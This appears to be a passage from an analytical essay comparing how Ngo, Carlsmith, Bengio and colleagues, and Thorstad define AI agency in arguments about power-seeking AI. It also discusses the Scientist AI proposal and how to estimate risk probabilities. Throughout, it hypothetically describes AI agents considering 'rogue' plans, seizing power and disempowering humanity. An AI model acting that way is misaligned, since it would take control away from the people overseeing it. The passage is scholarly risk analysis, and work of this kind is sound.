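Other writers divided agency differently. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, predates Carlsmith's report and describes agency as a combination of six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Consequentialism means judging plans by their outcomes, and scale is the extent to which distant or long-term effects influence the system's choices. A system can have each trait to a greater or lesser degree. A calculator probably has none of them, while a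 satellite navigator is a little consequentialist because it sends drivers round traffic jams. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees.

Agency also has its own premise in Ngo's argument, unlike in Carlsmith's. As *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* reports, the second of Ngo's four premises is that superintelligent AIs will be "autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals". He thinks the abilities that make up agency won't arise unless training selects for them. He points out that the human visual system does very useful processing without having goals of its own. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six traits.

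Ngo also gives reasons to expect the opposite. If developers train systems in rich, open-ended environments, systems that plan over long periods will tend to do better, especially against competitors. If several kinds of training work, developers will have commercial reasons to prefer the one that produces the most agentic systems. He leaves open which training methods developers will adopt.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who want to prevent agency, divide it into three properties in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another for no reason beyond the preference itself. They argue that a system needs all three to threaten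 human control, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

Their threshold for goal-directedness is low. A program trained to give accurate probabilities that an X-ray shows a tumour has no goal by this definition. If its developers make one answer count double in training, perhaps because they fear missing a tumour, the program has a preference. But it still doesn't model what happens to the patient, so it isn't an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense. A low threshold makes sense for people who want to build a system without goals, because they then have to remove even slight preferences. But crossing it would be a poor predictor of danger by itself.

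Bengio and colleagues also classify planning differently from Carlsmith. They treat it as a special kind of reasoning, and therefore as part of intelligence, and they place goals under goal-directedness. Carlsmith's "agentic planning" combines parts of both. A system that could work out the best plan for any goal, but favoured none of them, would satisfy the planning half of his clause but not the half about goals.

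### A scientist without goals

The proposed "Scientist AI" would have two components. One would produce theories that explain the available data and weigh each theory by how well it fits and how simple it is. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is true. An engineer might describe a new alloy, ask whether it will crack under a certain load and get back 12 per cent. Given the data and the theories, only one probability is correct, so the system couldn't choose a probability for its effects. In practice it would only approximate the correct one, which leaves some room for error. The evidence that it would work is limited, because researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on narrow problems, with much smaller neural networks than those of the leading AI models.

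If the Scientist AI did work, it would weaken Carlsmith's argument from usefulness as it applies to scientific research. Bengio and colleagues think that forming hypotheses and designing experiments don't require humanlike agency. A laboratory with twenty ideas and money for three could ask the Scientist AI what each experiment would probably reveal, and the researchers could then choose which to run.

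However, if the laboratory let another program choose and run the three most informative experiments, the combined system would be a planner. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They describe a user who asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The user supplies the goal, and software outside the Scientist AI takes the actions. They propose having the Scientist AI also estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and withholding any answer whose estimate exceeds a limit. They add that technical measures can't be enough and laws and treaties will be necessary. So even a successful Scientist AI wouldn't show that the incentives premise is false, because people could still want to run it in such a loop.

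### Comparing the schemes

Unlike these decompositions, Thorstad's restatement of Carlsmith's argument uses fewer words for agency. He takes it directly from a 2025 text by Carlsmith. Its first two claims are that it will become possible and financially feasible to build "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith had already used this phrase as shorthand in the abstract of the 2021 report. The table compares Thorstad's version with the other schemes.

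| Scheme | Can a system be capable without being agentic? | Reason to expect agency | Probability | What would count against agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2020 | Yes | Open-ended training and commercial pressure | None | Systems that surpass experts but have little of the six traits |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Yes | Usefulness, available techniques, byproducts | 80% for the incentives premise | Equally good, equally cheap tools that developers can keep from planning |
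| Carlsmith, 2025 | Yes | Companies are trying to build it, and it may arise unintentionally | None | Capable systems that lack any one of the four agency prerequisites |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Competition between companies and between countries | None | A Scientist AI that people use in place of agents |
| Thorstad's restatement | The wording doesn't say | None, because he disputes a later step | None | Unclear |

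All four fuller schemes let a critic accept that AI will be extremely capable but deny that it will be agentic, so none is open to the simple charge of smuggling agency in with capability. Their reasons for expecting agency are also similar and mostly concern what people will want to build. They differ most on whether agency could arise unintentionally. Carlsmith thinks it could emerge even in systems trained only to predict text, whereas Ngo expects it only where training rewards it.

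Only the 2021 report gives a number, and that number covers more than agency. Bengio and colleagues treat the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and argue that its severity justifies caution. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10 per cent, but that figure is for the overall risk.

The 2025 essay's decomposition is the easiest to test, because each of its requirements suggests a different experiment. To test whether planning drives a behaviour, researchers could change what the system believes about the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. To measure coherence, they could interrupt a long task, offer the system a competing one and see whether it returns to the first. Ngo's six traits are harder to test because they have no cut-off, so a system that scored moderately on all of them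 could support either side.

Thorstad's version suits his purpose, since he argues against the claim that agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. But a low probability for its first premise doesn't show whether someone doubts that the systems will be powerful enough or doubts that they will be agents. Thorstad's example of an objection to that premise is a doubt about power, that it may not be feasible by 2070 to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. Later in the paper he raises a doubt about agency, remarking that AI systems may not be well described as having and optimising goals, but he sets it aside.

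The joint phrase also makes the second premise look better supported than it is. Companies obviously have strong incentives to build powerful systems, and a reader who thinks of that evidence may accept "powerful and agentic" without looking for evidence about "agentic". The phrase doesn't mention strategic awareness, so readers have to infer it from "relevantly", which covers whatever the later premises require.

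### Whether the finer division removes the ambiguity

The delivery example showed how a reader could accept weak planning when judging the incentives and then assume strong planning when judging the danger. In the 2025 terms, a weak planner meets the first three agency prerequisites and a strong planner meets all four. This division lets a reader see that the evidence that companies buy AI agents mostly doesn't bear on the fourth.

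Separate names make such a switch easier to notice but don't prevent it. Carlsmith says that by "AI agents" he means, by default, systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites. A footnote relaxes this to include systems that perhaps don't actively consider going rogue but have the broad awareness they would need to do so. "Agent" thus again covers both the grid system that ignores power and the one that would seize it. Carlsmith has a reason for this, since the wide search that makes a planner useful may also turn up rogue plans. But that is a prediction about the fourth requirement, and it needs defending each time the argument relies on it.

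Words like "adequate" bring back some of the old difficulty. A horizon is adequate if it is long enough for the system to gain power and use it, so the required length depends on how quickly the system could do both. One week could be too short for a system that needs a year to build up influence but long enough for one that needs a day. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how capable a product is before they can decide whether it meets this requirement. The incentive prerequisites come even closer to assuming the conclusion. If a system's best option is to go rogue, it has considered that option, and it reliably does what it judges best, then it will go rogue more or less by definition. This is acceptable as long as the reader understands that the evidence must show that such systems will exist.

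### The price of more conditions

The 2025 essay replaces one clause with four agency requirements and adds two about motivation, before any about incentives. These requirements tend to be met together, because a company that builds a useful assistant for week-long projects will have built something that plans, acts on its plans, sticks to them and cares about results. Given the first, the others are much more likely than they would be separately. A reader who gives each of the six a 90 per cent chance and multiplies them as if they were independent gets 53 per cent (0.9^6), and might wrongly conclude that the finer division has nearly halved the risk. This is another instance of the multiple-stage fallacy.

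A better method is to group the requirements that go together and estimate the doubtful ones separately. Suppose a reader gives 95 per cent, as a group, to the four requirements that Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet. She then gives 80 per cent to the agent considering rogue options and 80 per cent to its planning far enough ahead, each time assuming that the earlier requirements hold. The total is about 61 per cent (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80). These figures are invented, but the calculation has only three terms, and it shows that most of her doubt concerns two specific requirements that researchers can investigate.

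But she can't simply multiply the 5 per cent from 2021 by 61 per cent, because that would count some doubts twice. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for alignment difficulty already takes into account planners that would never think of seeking power, and his later figures take into account planners that would think of it but decide it isn't worth the risk. To use the finer scheme, she would have to estimate the later premises again for systems that meet all six requirements, and those estimates would probably be higher.

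The finer scheme also changes what the probabilities are about. The 2021 premises are about whether some systems of a certain type, APS systems, will cause harm. Planning-driven behaviour and the consideration of rogue options are about what a system does on a particular occasion. If an AI agent considered a rogue plan in only one task out of 10,000, but its copies did a million tasks a day, they would consider about a hundred such plans daily. They might reject all of them, and most would concern small things, such as a blocked file. A low probability on a single occasion is compatible with a high probability that it happens somewhere, so anyone estimating the risk has to specify which of the two they mean.
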